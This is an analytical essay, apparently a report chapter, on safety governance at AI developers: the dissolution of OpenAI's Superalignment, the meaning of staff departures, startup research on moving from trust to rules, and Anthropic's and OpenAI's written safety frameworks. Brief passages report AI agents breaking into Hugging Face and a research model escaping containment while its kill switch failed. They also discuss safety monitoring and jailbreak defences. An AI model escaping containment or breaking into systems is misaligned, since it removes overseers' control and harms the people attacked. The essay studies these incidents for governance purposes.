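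Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the separate subjects. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, but that probably matters less than whether anyone combines their findings. A model might be only moderately good at biology and hacking, yet dangerous when someone uses it for both. By OpenAI's account, Jain is in a position to notice this kind of risk. Outsiders would need to know whether she has her own staff to look for it or only receives three reports.

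### Separate teams or embedded researchers

People who think safety needs its own organization see each of these changes as a loss, but there is a respectable case that it doesn't need one. Several safety experts told The Information in 2024 that separating Superalignment from the rest of research may have been a mistake from the start, partly because a separate group can create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. Brockman and Altman made a similar argument when they called for a tight feedback loop and harmony between safety and capabilities.

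An embedded safety researcher depends less on a single ally, because a dozen colleagues know her work. She also hears about a project while colleagues are still designing it, and can suggest a safer version before anyone has promised a launch date. In Vaughan's account, by contrast, NASA's outside safety regulators learned of a fault only if the engineers had already classed it as serious.

The drawback is that an embedded researcher usually needs the research leader's approval for her budget and promotion. If she thinks his project should stop, she has to tell the person who benefits most from continuing it. If research and safety have separate heads who disagree, they may have to take the dispute to the chief executive, who at least learns that it exists. A single executive who runs both can settle the dispute, perhaps well, without anyone more senior learning of it.

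OpenAI still did serious safety work after the closures. Tomek Korbak helped write its safety strategy and investigated why the written reasoning of its newest models had become harder to monitor. Jasmine Wang, who had returned in 2025, co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and colleagues describe this work in the letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. Their account is good evidence that safety research continued after Superalignment, but it doesn't show that the new arrangement worked better than the old one.

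The number of objections raised just before launch cannot show whether embedding safety researchers works, because it would fall if they caught problems early and also if they had lost influence and given up objecting. If embedding works, safety staff should also hear of projects sooner, get more of their requests for computing power approved, and change more plans at the design stage. If the mergers have weakened them, early changes should fall along with late objections.

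OpenAI could check this in its own records by comparing similar projects before and after each reorganization. It would have to allow for its models becoming more capable, since a more dangerous model gives staff more to object to. Outsiders could try a cruder test by counting how many of the 25 or so people from Superalignment still published on controlling advanced AI two years after the move. Daniel Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that some of them had been able to continue similar projects elsewhere in the company. Nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements systematically, so the experts' opinion about us-versus-them thinking remains untested.

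Formal power can support both separate and embedded safety staff. When OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members, all of them directors. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that he left the committee in September. The company also gave the committee authority to delay a release over safety concerns, which it keeps when its members change. But a director who visits a few times a year still needs a researcher of either kind inside the company who will say that something is wrong.

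### Why counts of departures mislead

Influence is hard to observe directly, so commentators often count the safety staff who leave. Kokotajlo told Fortune that a group of about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had shrunk to about 16 during 2024. He described the departures as people giving up individually rather than as a coordinated walkout.

At a company that keeps 90% of its staff each year, about two people out of 30 would leave in eight months. OpenAI's early policy staff left much faster. Of 29 employees who wrote four papers with Brundage in 2019 and 2020, only five remained in October 2024, a rate of roughly 70% staying each year. At that rate, about six of the 30 would have left. Kokotajlo's estimate of fourteen departures is well above both figures, so something beyond ordinary turnover was probably happening. But the 29 included founders of Anthropic,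 so they are a poor guide to normal turnover, and Kokotajlo is a critic of the company.

The departures of summer 2026 are harder to interpret. OpenAI's head of ethics, head of safety systems and chief futurist all left within weeks, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. The chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, who had been on medical leave, also left, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders before a public share offering. Listing only the safety exits would make a general upheaval look like a purge of safety staff.

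Money can raise or lower the number of departures. An employee with valuable unvested shares may stay even if nobody listens to her. Someone who has just sold her shares can afford to leave over a minor disagreement. Rival offers also affect the number. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work after Leike, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and then to Murati's Thinking Machines Lab the following February. If each of Schulman's moves counts against the company he left, Anthropic and OpenAI look equally bad, although he spent about six months at Anthropic and almost nine years at OpenAI.

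Departures at other developers also need careful interpretation. Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until he resigned in February 2026, but his resignation alone is little evidence of whether his successor had less influence. xAI lost half its founding members, but they were not a safety team. Nobody can tell how their exits affected safety there without knowing which of them had argued for caution and whether Musk listened.

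Counts of departures also leave out arrivals. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. A company that loses ten safety researchers and hires twelve has more of them than before, but the newcomers may need years to earn the standing of those who left.

A better argument for taking resignations seriously considers what people gave up by leaving. Soon after Leike left, Lawfare published an argument that people who believe AI could be catastrophic have a strong motive to stay at a leading developer, because that is the best place to do safety research and raise the alarm. If they leave anyway, according to this argument, they must think the company has abandoned its commitment to safety. This applies well to Kokotajlo, who expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, but less well to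 Leike, who could do similar research at a competitor. Leike may have decided only that Anthropic would give him more computing power, which would still be a criticism of OpenAI, but a milder one.

Even a complete count of the safety staff who leave would miss some of the departures that matter most for safety. If the head of research at the forty-person company took a job elsewhere, the count would not include him, because he never worked on safety. The chemist would still work there, but she would have to persuade someone she didn't know to give her the three days.

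## What happened to startups that moved from trust to rules

A company could spare the chemist that conversation by writing down her right to three more days. Founders often resist such rules because they fear losing whatever made the company work when it was small. The best evidence on this fear comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which tracked the young Silicon Valley firms in Burton's sample from 1994 to 2001. It is best known for finding that firms which changed their founder's approach to managing people were about three times as likely to fail. Most of the firms that changed did not move to rules, so the finding is not strong evidence against introducing them.

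### The Stanford project and its five blueprints

The researchers approached 376 firms, and 173 took part, according to *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001). Each had at least 10 employees, and few were more than ten years old. In 1996 the median firm had 89 employees (*Designing and Leading the Entrepreneurial Organization*, MIT Sloan School of Management course slides), so most were about the size of a small AI developer. Interviewers asked founders whether they had a model or blueprint for the organization in mind when they started, and asked current chief executives whether they had one now.

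Burton sorted the answers by attachment, selection and control. Founders expected people to stay for love of the company, interesting work or money. They hired for skills that an immediate task required, for long-term potential, or for fit with colleagues. With four kinds of control, there were 36 possible combinations, but five of them covered 57% of the firms Burton could classify.

| Blueprint | Why people stay | What the firm hires for | What controls the work | Share of firms |
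| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers and culture | 32.5% |
| Star | Interesting work | Potential | Professional standards | 8.4% |
| Commitment | Love of the company | Fit | Peers and culture | 7.1% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 5.2% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | The founder | 3.9% |

One founder with a commitment blueprint wanted a company "where people would only leave when they retire". A founder with an autocratic blueprint summed up the arrangement as "You work, you get paid." The engineering and bureaucracy blueprints differ only in how the firm controls work, so a founder can move from engineering to bureaucracy by replacing peer pressure with procedures. Moving from commitment to bureaucracy means changing all three dimensions of the blueprint.

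*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) explains why firms might adopt employment practices that fit together. A firm that trains people heavily gains more from choosing them carefully and keeping them. Employees also learn what a firm expects more quickly if its practices are consistent, especially if they resemble something familiar, such as a family or a university department. For example, a founder who calls the staff a family and then introduces time sheets makes both messages less convincing.

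Founders' blueprints also predicted how many managers and administrators a firm employed years later. They predicted this better than the current chief executive's blueprint did, according to AcaWiki's *Building the iron cage*, which summarizes a 1999 paper from the project. A new leader may therefore inherit an organization that still runs largely on the founder's assumptions about rules.

### What changing the blueprint cost

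Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, treated a firm as changed if its chief executive described a different blueprint from its founder's. They followed the firms until June 2001. A firm counted as a failure if it closed, disappeared without trace, or sold itself in what press reports described as a defeat. The people who judged those reports did not know the firm's blueprint.

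Of the 154 firms with enough data, 28 failed. At any given time, firms that had changed their blueprint were a little over three times as likely to fail as otherwise similar firms that had not. This estimate is imprecise because so few firms failed, and the published statistics imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 to about 9 times. Just under half the firms had changed their blueprint, and a rough calculation suggests that about 27% of them failed during the study, compared with about 10% of the rest. Hiring an outsider as chief executive made no detectable difference to the risk of failure by itself.

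Changing the blueprint had no clear effect on whether a firm went public. But among the 42 firms that went public after joining the study, those that had changed their blueprint without hiring an outside chief executive grew 5% a month more slowly in market value. Hannan and colleagues compounded this over three years to get a 5.8-fold gap. In their equation, however, a firm's existing advantage fades slightly each month. Allowing for that reduces the gap to between threefold and fourfold.

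Startups that changed their blueprint also tended to lose more staff. Baron and colleagues had turnover figures from 101 firms, where an average of 13% of employees left each year. They calculated that changing all three dimensions raised annual turnover by about 4 percentage points. This is too low, because their model predicts the square root of turnover and they squared the difference between two predictions. Squaring each prediction before subtracting gives about 14 points, enough to double a typical firm's turnover.

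Long-serving employees seem to have left in the greatest numbers, though Baron and colleagues could not see who left and inferred this from the mix of people who remained. For each dimension that changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was about 4.6 points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5.1 points higher, after controlling for factors such as the firm's age and growth. The researchers called this "old guard disenchantment". Early employees had joined on mostly unwritten terms, which the company had then changed.

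### Hannan's dilemma

In an interview with Rigoglioso (2007), Michael Hannan, who co-led the project, concluded from it that "bureaucratic and autocratic models work better" for companies trying to scale up, but that moving to them from a star or commitment blueprint is dangerous. If he is right, the forty-person company will struggle once it has 1,000 employees unless it adopts rules, but adopting them may prevent it from reaching that size.

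The project's data on who changed to what give this only limited support.

| Founder's blueprint | Firms | Same category later | Moved to bureaucracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | 49 | 25 | 12 |
| Star | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Commitment | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Bureaucracy | 8 | 5 | – |
| Autocracy | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| None of the five | 70 | 48 | 8 |

Seventy-five firms changed their blueprint, including some that swapped one unclassified combination for another. Only 21 moved to bureaucracy, and of those, one had been a star firm and none had been a commitment firm. Four commitment firms switched to an unclassified blueprint, and none of them failed, because no firm with a commitment founder did. Hannan and colleagues also checked whether particular changes were especially harmful or helpful, and found no reliable pattern for failure. They had good evidence that changing was risky in general,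 but very little about firms that went from close personal commitment to written rules.

The turnover data support Hannan's argument better. Firms that moved from an engineering or unclassified blueprint to bureaucracy lost more staff than firms that kept their blueprint. The one firm that moved from a star blueprint to bureaucracy lost even more, but a single case is weak evidence.

Hannan's claim that rules work better in larger firms may well be true, but he and his colleagues did not report how each blueprint performed at different firm sizes. Rigoglioso also wrote that bureaucratic and autocratic models led to the highest failure rates. But in the 2006 paper, firms founded on the bureaucratic model were no more likely to fail than those founded on the engineering model, and their estimated risk of failure was slightly lower. There were only eight such bureaucratic firms, too few to show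 that starting with rules is safe.

The same caution applies to the project's most attractive result. Firms with commitment founders never failed, and they went public at about three times the rate of engineering firms. The absence of failures doesn't prove that trust works, because there were only 11 of these firms. If each had faced the sample's average failure rate of 18%, there would still have been about an 11% chance that none failed.

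Among firms that kept their founder's blueprint, no group had significantly lower turnover than the bureaucracies. This surprised Baron and colleagues, because Silicon Valley engineers were known to dislike bureaucracy. They suspected that such founders had planned for growth and hired people who were comfortable with it. A founder who starts with formal rules also avoids having to make the risky switch from trust to rules later. One such founder wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive and introduced written performance reviews in the first year, when the firm had fewer than 50 people. The interviewer described her systems as suitable for a far larger company, yet she was on excellent terms with her staff and few left.

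### Did the change cause the failures?

Firms may be more likely to change when they are already in trouble. Founders and chief executives told the researchers that investors sometimes pressed them to tighten control during a financial crisis, and Hannan said that firms often changed how they managed employees in order to cut costs. A firm running out of money might introduce strict spending approvals in March and close in October. The data would show a change followed by a failure, even if the approvals had kept the firm open longer.

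To address this objection, Hannan and colleagues measured each firm's blueprint before the period in which they counted failures, which rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation. They also controlled for revenue and venture capital funding, and found that only industry, revenue and age predicted which firms would change. In the earlier turnover study, controlling for layoffs and for financial or legal turmoil did not weaken the link between changing the blueprint and losing staff.

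These checks help, but they leave considerable doubt. Revenue was missing from about a third of the monthly records, and the researchers set it to zero. The check for turmoil covered turnover, not failure. Hannan and colleagues also argued that if changing the blueprint were merely a sign of hidden weakness, investors would have noticed and valued the firm lower when it went public, which they didn't. But investors may discover a weakness only later, and firms strong enough to go public are a poor guide to the ones that collapsed.

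Another difficulty is that the project measured change by comparing a founder's memory of the company's beginning with a chief executive's description of the present, and these were often different people. When a founder was still chief executive, 64% of firms showed no change, compared with 24% when someone else had taken over. Some of that gap must be real, since new leaders do change things, but two people can also describe the same company differently. Random errors in these descriptions would normally hide an effect rather than create one, so they are a smaller worry than the possibility that firms changed because they were already in trouble.

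The categories depended partly on the researchers' choices. The first report, on 100 firms, had four blueprints, one of them called "factory", while later papers had five. When an answer was unclear, the coders defaulted to skills, interesting work and peer control. Together these make up the engineering blueprint, so its lead in the table is partly a result of that default.

Baron and colleagues described their findings as "suggestive, not definitive", and that seems right for the whole project. It is reasonable to believe that changing the terms on which people joined a company does some damage, but the evidence is much too weak to support a figure as specific as "three times".

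### Young internet firms with more structure

*Revisiting Burns and Stalker* (Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch, 2006) seems to point the other way. Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker had argued in 1961 that firms in fast-changing industries do better with loose, "organic" structures than with rigid, "mechanistic" ones. Sine and his co-authors thought this was wrong for new firms, which start out with little structure. In their data, internet ventures from 1996 to 2001 did better if their founding teams had more formal and specialized roles and if the firms put more of their effort into administration.

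The reasoning builds on Stinchcombe's point about quarrels over roles in new organizations. A founder who has agreed in writing to look after security does not have to renegotiate that duty whenever a problem comes up. David Kirsch discusses a study of early internet service providers in the University of Maryland's *faculty research profile david kirsch*. He says most entrepreneurs spend very little time organizing internally, but companies with more structure and more defined roles tended to perform better over time.

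Kirsch called this a correlation. It may arise because experienced founders are better at both defining roles and running companies, or because ventures with plenty of money can afford administrators. Defined roles in a founding team are also a modest kind of formality, since a company can agree that one founder handles security and another handles sales without having a rulebook.

The two studies can be reconciled because they made different comparisons. Sine and colleagues compared young firms that had more structure with young firms that had less, while Hannan and colleagues compared firms that changed with firms that stayed the same. Both results could be true if structure is useful but changing to it late is harmful. A founder who accepted both would introduce a few rules when the company had ten or twenty people, before anyone had joined expecting none.

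Later research has not settled how much new firms should change. Alexy, Poetz and colleagues (2021) note that some studies find young organizations adapting their design as they grow, while others find that the original design persists. Harvard Business Review's *Start-Ups That Last* uses case studies of fast-growing companies to advise start-ups to hire specialists and add layers of management as headcount rises. That is probably sensible, but case studies of companies that scaled successfully can't show how many others did the same and failed.

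Rules don't necessarily make an organization more closed either. Brandtner (2023) found that more bureaucratic organizations were the first to encounter new ideals of transparency and inclusion, because they had adopted digital communication tools sooner. They then adapted their existing management practices to become more open. This gives founders some reason to doubt that written procedures will end the free discussion their company depends on.

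### Rules that help people and rules that force them

How much damage rules do may depend on what kind they are. Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, noted that earlier research conflicted. Some studies linked written procedures to stress, absence and lower job satisfaction. Others found that procedures made people less alienated by making clear what their job was. Adler and Borys suggested that researchers had measured how many rules people had, but not how good the rules were.

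They distinguished enabling rules, which help people do their work, from coercive rules, which force effort or obedience out of them. Their model was the photocopier. Xerox's machines had become so complicated by the 1970s that people walked away from paper jams. The company could have tried to build a copier that never needed human intelligence, but instead it redesigned the machine so that users could see what had gone wrong and fix it. Written procedures can work in the same way. Four features make them enabling:

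- People can repair a procedure when it goes wrong, and a departure from it may lead to a better version.
- They know the reasons for each step.
- They can see how their own task fits into the wider process.
- The procedure leaves room for their judgement.

Adler and Borys saw coercive rules at a company with an international quality certificate. Engineers wrote the procedures, and workers had to sign them like a contract. Workers thought the signatures existed to protect their bosses, and they secretly worked around the procedures. At NUMMI, a California car plant that used Toyota's methods, the rules were at least as detailed, but workers timed their own tasks and wrote down the best method with their supervisors. If a worker departed from it, either the worker needed more training or the method needed revising.

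In the forty-person company, a coercive rule might require the chemist to sign a one-page form stating "toxicity testing complete". The form has no space for her to note that a few answers seem slightly too helpful, and her signature mainly protects the head of research if something goes wrong. An enabling version, also one page, would explain why the company tests these compounds, include the best report from an earlier release, and tell her who reads her findings and how to change the test if it misses something. She would probably use only the enabling version when nobody was checking.

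The theory fits release decisions less well than it fits factory work. Adler and Borys were mostly concerned with people using a procedure to do their own job, whereas a release rule also has to stop people, including the chief executive. The freedom to repair a rule is valuable when a chemist improves a test during routine work, but dangerous when the head of research relaxes the threshold the night before a launch. A company could let anyone propose changes at any time but apply them only from the next release. That restriction would need to be coercive, and the chief executive would experience it that way.

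Adler and Borys cite the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's observation that safety rules usually serve both managers and workers. This makes sense in a mine or a factory, where the workers get hurt. But most of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt don't work at the company that releases it, so the company's staff and managers may share an interest in ignoring safety rules. Adler later argued that employees usually experience bureaucracy as enabling and coercive at once. A good release rule would probably feel like both, depending on whether an employee wanted more or less time before release.

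### What carries over to safety

The Stanford researchers measured business success, which can conflict with safety. A company that closed because it refused to sell a dangerous product would count as a failure in their data, while one that sold it and prospered would count as a success. Even if introducing rules did make a company three times as likely to fail, the rules might still be worth having when the alternative was a serious risk to outsiders. Founders of AI companies often reply that a careful company that fails leaves the field to careless ones. That may be true, but the Stanford data cannot be used to test it because the claim is about competitors.

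A blueprint is also much broader than a safety rule. If the forty-person company wrote a page on who approves a release, its engineers could still choose their own methods, hire people they liked and argue in the company chat. The Stanford project doesn't show that one binding rule like this endangers a company. The larger safety frameworks of leading AI developers affect more people's work, but even those leave most of the blueprint unchanged.

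The findings about long-serving staff apply better to AI developers, because they concern how people react when an employer breaks an understanding with them, whatever the company makes. If a badly handled reorganization drives these employees out, the company could have a written procedure but lack the experience needed to apply it. Founders can reduce this risk by asking early employees to write the rules, as the NUMMI workers did, and by introducing the rules before a crisis makes them look like a punishment.

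But early employees at an AI company may have joined mainly to prevent a catastrophe, a motive the blueprints do not cover, rather than out of attachment to the company, the work or the money. Anthropic, for example, selects for fit much as the commitment firms did, but partly for fit with a cause outside the company. Employees with that motive may welcome a rule that makes caution binding, and may leave if the company refuses to write one. Jan Leike's complaint when he left OpenAI was partly about computing power, which a clearer written promise might have secured.

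## Written safety rules at growing AI developers

Anthropic had already written down many of its safety promises when Jan Leike joined in May 2024. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it had at most 300 staff, and had issued nine versions by July 2026. Together, these versions are probably the most detailed public record of a growing AI developer turning informal practice into rules. The company withdrew the boldest of those rules after about two and a half years.

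### What each part of Anthropic's policy replaces

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models were then at level 2. A level 3 model would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying a release whenever its safeguards were not ready for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the same main parts, but most of them work differently.

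| Part of the policy | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Informal safeguard it stands in for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Reports to the board every quarter | Also approves training and release decisions | Personal standing of safety staff |
| Thresholds | Anthropic pauses if its safeguards are not ready | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry | Deciding by discussion |
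| Risk reports | Test results go to the board | A public report every three to six months | Knowing what colleagues are doing |
| Outside review | No requirement | Compulsory for some reports on very capable models | Relying on a leader's word |
| Staff reporting | A promise to set up a channel before level 3 | Anonymous reports, with a choice of recipients | Speaking up |

Anthropic's policy does not replace the need to hire people who care about risk, and its other parts rely on such people to work. The company expects employees who read the full risk reports to object if the public version leaves out too much, but employees who didn't care about risk would have little reason to read the full reports.

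Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has duties that a respected safety researcher would otherwise have to take on uninvited. The officer reviews major contracts as part of the job, whereas at OpenAI, Dario Amodei had to find a troubling contract provision himself and read it aloud to Sam Altman. Sam McCandlish was the first officer, and Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. Both are co-founders of Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether colleagues defer to the post or to the founder. The officer and the chief executive jointly make the final decision on a risk report, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

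Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular security clearance were entitled to read the unredacted risk reports. Version 3.4 guarantees them only to "at least 200" employees, and the rest of the cleared staff get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth". At the February 2026 headcount of 2,500, 200 people would be 8% of the staff. They presumably include most of those who would understand the missing passages, but someone outside the group might also notice a problem, like the chemist at the imaginary forty-person company, who was not an obvious person to consult about a mail server.

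Staff can report a suspected breach to the officer or to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and a director receives complaints about the officer. Anthropic (2026) notes in its log of policy updates that employees can now also make informal inquiries about possible breaches. This should help people who aren't sure whether their concern counts. The channel still covers only breaches of the policy. A chemist who finds a few of a model's answers slightly too helpful may have nothing to report, because the model may have passed every test.

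Outside review is the least developed part of these rules. Anthropic must arrange a review only if a report covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research and omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it has reworded the definition twice since February 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must approve the reviewers and has been able to demand a review since April. Reviewers have 30 days to publish their comments, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for them before acting. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the new reports but pointed out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

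### How the thresholds worked in practice

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included an explicit safety margin. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvement in methods. The tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the model became dangerous. If a model passed just below the warning point, its next test would come at just under four times that compute. The danger point would still be about 1.5 times higher, whereas testing at sixfold intervals would have left no margin.

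A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but it could be measured because the deadline was written down. OpenAI's conditions for releasing GPT-2 were too vague to allow such a check.

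Anthropic responded partly by loosening the rule. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval produced rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its restrictions. That may be correct, but outsiders will find it hard to trust a change made so soon before the company had to meet the standard.

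The best evidence that the rules changed behaviour comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic. He believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Researchers had to build classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Other teams then had to run the classifiers cheaply in live products, handle complaints about harmless requests being blocked, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get partner companies to use the same protections. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous, but a public goal backed by the leaders gave them a common reason to cooperate.

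At the forty-person company, the engineer could do all of this by Thursday. Karnofsky describes a company where the same job involves several departments, and a written goal seems to have served the same purpose there as the chemist's daily presence. He has an obvious interest in the policy's success, but he doubts whether jailbreak defences deserved so much effort and thinks the push to protect model weights may have drawn attention from duller security problems.

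### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's commitment to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fell short. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. Version 3.0 also omits version 1.0's promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause.

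Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but this did not show that they were dangerous, and that governments had acted slowly. It added that some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company, since the research organization RAND had called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

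Version 1.0 had already addressed competition. It said that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that he never saw it as a promise to stop alone, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

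He also says that declaring that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop for years, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he thinks people will assess risk more honestly if an alarming answer has less drastic consequences.

This account of what happens when the people who judge a test also bear the consequences of failing it is persuasive. But Anthropic could have addressed the conflict of interest by having someone else judge the test. Instead, it mostly reduced the consequences of failing, and outside review only partly addresses the conflict. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

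In most circumstances, then, Anthropic's leaders again decide whether to stop by weighing the arguments, as a small team would. They now have to publish their reasoning and, if it depends heavily on what competitors are doing, get the approval of the board and the trust. These requirements make the decision much easier to criticize afterwards than one made in conversation, but they don't determine it in advance.

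### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI scored models from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and could not release a model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide. Unlike OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, the framework was public from the start.

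The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was an early test of the framework. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The framework specified which score would stop a release but set no minimum time for the tests, so the leaders could follow it and still meet the date by giving the testers less time.

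In April 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, revised its framework so that it could lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic later made a similar change.

The framework had more visible effects in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and was slowing its development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, linked new safeguards to the evidence about Astra and to the incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

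For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it meant to release. Some of this work had resumed when Liu (2026) reported on the pause for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also introduced monitoring designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

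That is a real expense for a company whose investors were already disappointed by its growth. But the pause came only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, so it is impossible to say whether the written threshold or the embarrassment did more to cause it. Liu also quotes sceptics who suspected that "safety" could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could rule this out only by seeing the test results and the plans for the run.

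TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model escaped from a restricted environment. Around the start of October, OpenAI shelved a launch of Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. In 2024, by contrast, testers had to fit their work around the launch date. The decision to shelve Astra is encouraging, but one case doesn't show that OpenAI will consistently hold back models that fail its tests.

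### What high-reliability organizations do

A high-reliability organization runs hazardous work with very few serious accidents. Researchers at Berkeley developed the idea in the 1980s by studying American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits these organizations share in *Managing the Unexpected*. Staff treat a near miss as evidence that something is wrong rather than as proof that the system works. They distrust tidy summaries, such as the line "Chemistry: acceptable with filter" that reaches the head of a large company. They watch the work closely, practise recovering from failures, and in an emergency let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

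In a much-repeated story from the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the planes already in the air to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day they honoured the seaman at a ceremony. This showed everyone on board how commanders treated people who admitted mistakes, even when the admission caused an expensive interruption.

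People who want AI developers to copy these habits often warn that it will be hard. A company can have only two or three real priorities, and anything ranked lower is set aside for the next launch. When work stops, managers also have to find something for idle researchers to do, and a researcher who disagrees with the pause can take what she knows to a competitor. Hospitals have also tried to learn from the carriers, and Genesis Health System in Iowa reported that its programme took about eight years to reduce its rate of serious safety events. At a company that triples in size each year and keeps 90% of its existing staff, only about 3% of employees have been there for more than three years.

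Aircraft carriers give some reason to be less pessimistic about turnover, because they remain safe even though their crews are young and change constantly. The crews rely on heavy training, detailed procedures and constant repetition of the same few operations. An AI developer can copy the training and procedures, but each new model may behave in ways that nobody has practised for. Developers are also under pressure to release models before their competitors do, which the navy is not.

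If habits take too long to form, a company could impose strict rules instead. Karnofsky warns that staff who have to carry out a precaution they find unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and that such rules can turn staff against safety work in general. In Adler and Borys's example of coercive rules, workers who signed procedures to protect their bosses behaved in much the same way.

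Nearly all the classic examples of highly reliable organizations answer to an outside authority. American nuclear plants have government inspectors permanently on site, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare them. Good habits and imposed rules can evidently coexist. It is much less clear that the habits would survive commercial pressure without the inspectors, because few organizations have tried.

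### Robinson's case for layers of backup

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026. By Constantin's account, he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this approach no longer worked, citing its failure to stop its AI from going rogue in tests. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies did not know how to do this but that other people did.

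If a company has three independent checks, each of which misses one dangerous model in ten, together they miss only one in 1,000. But if something such as a mistaken belief that everyone shares defeats all three at once in 2% of cases, the overall miss rate rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 21 in 1,000. A fourth check of the same kind would lower that only to about 20 in 1,000.

Backup checks work better when they differ from one another. Three friends who trained at the same lab may share a blind spot, and so may a model and its monitor. The political scientist Scott Sagan has also argued that backups can make people careless, because each person assumes someone else will catch the error. For a small team, one reviewer from outside the company may be more useful than two more colleagues.

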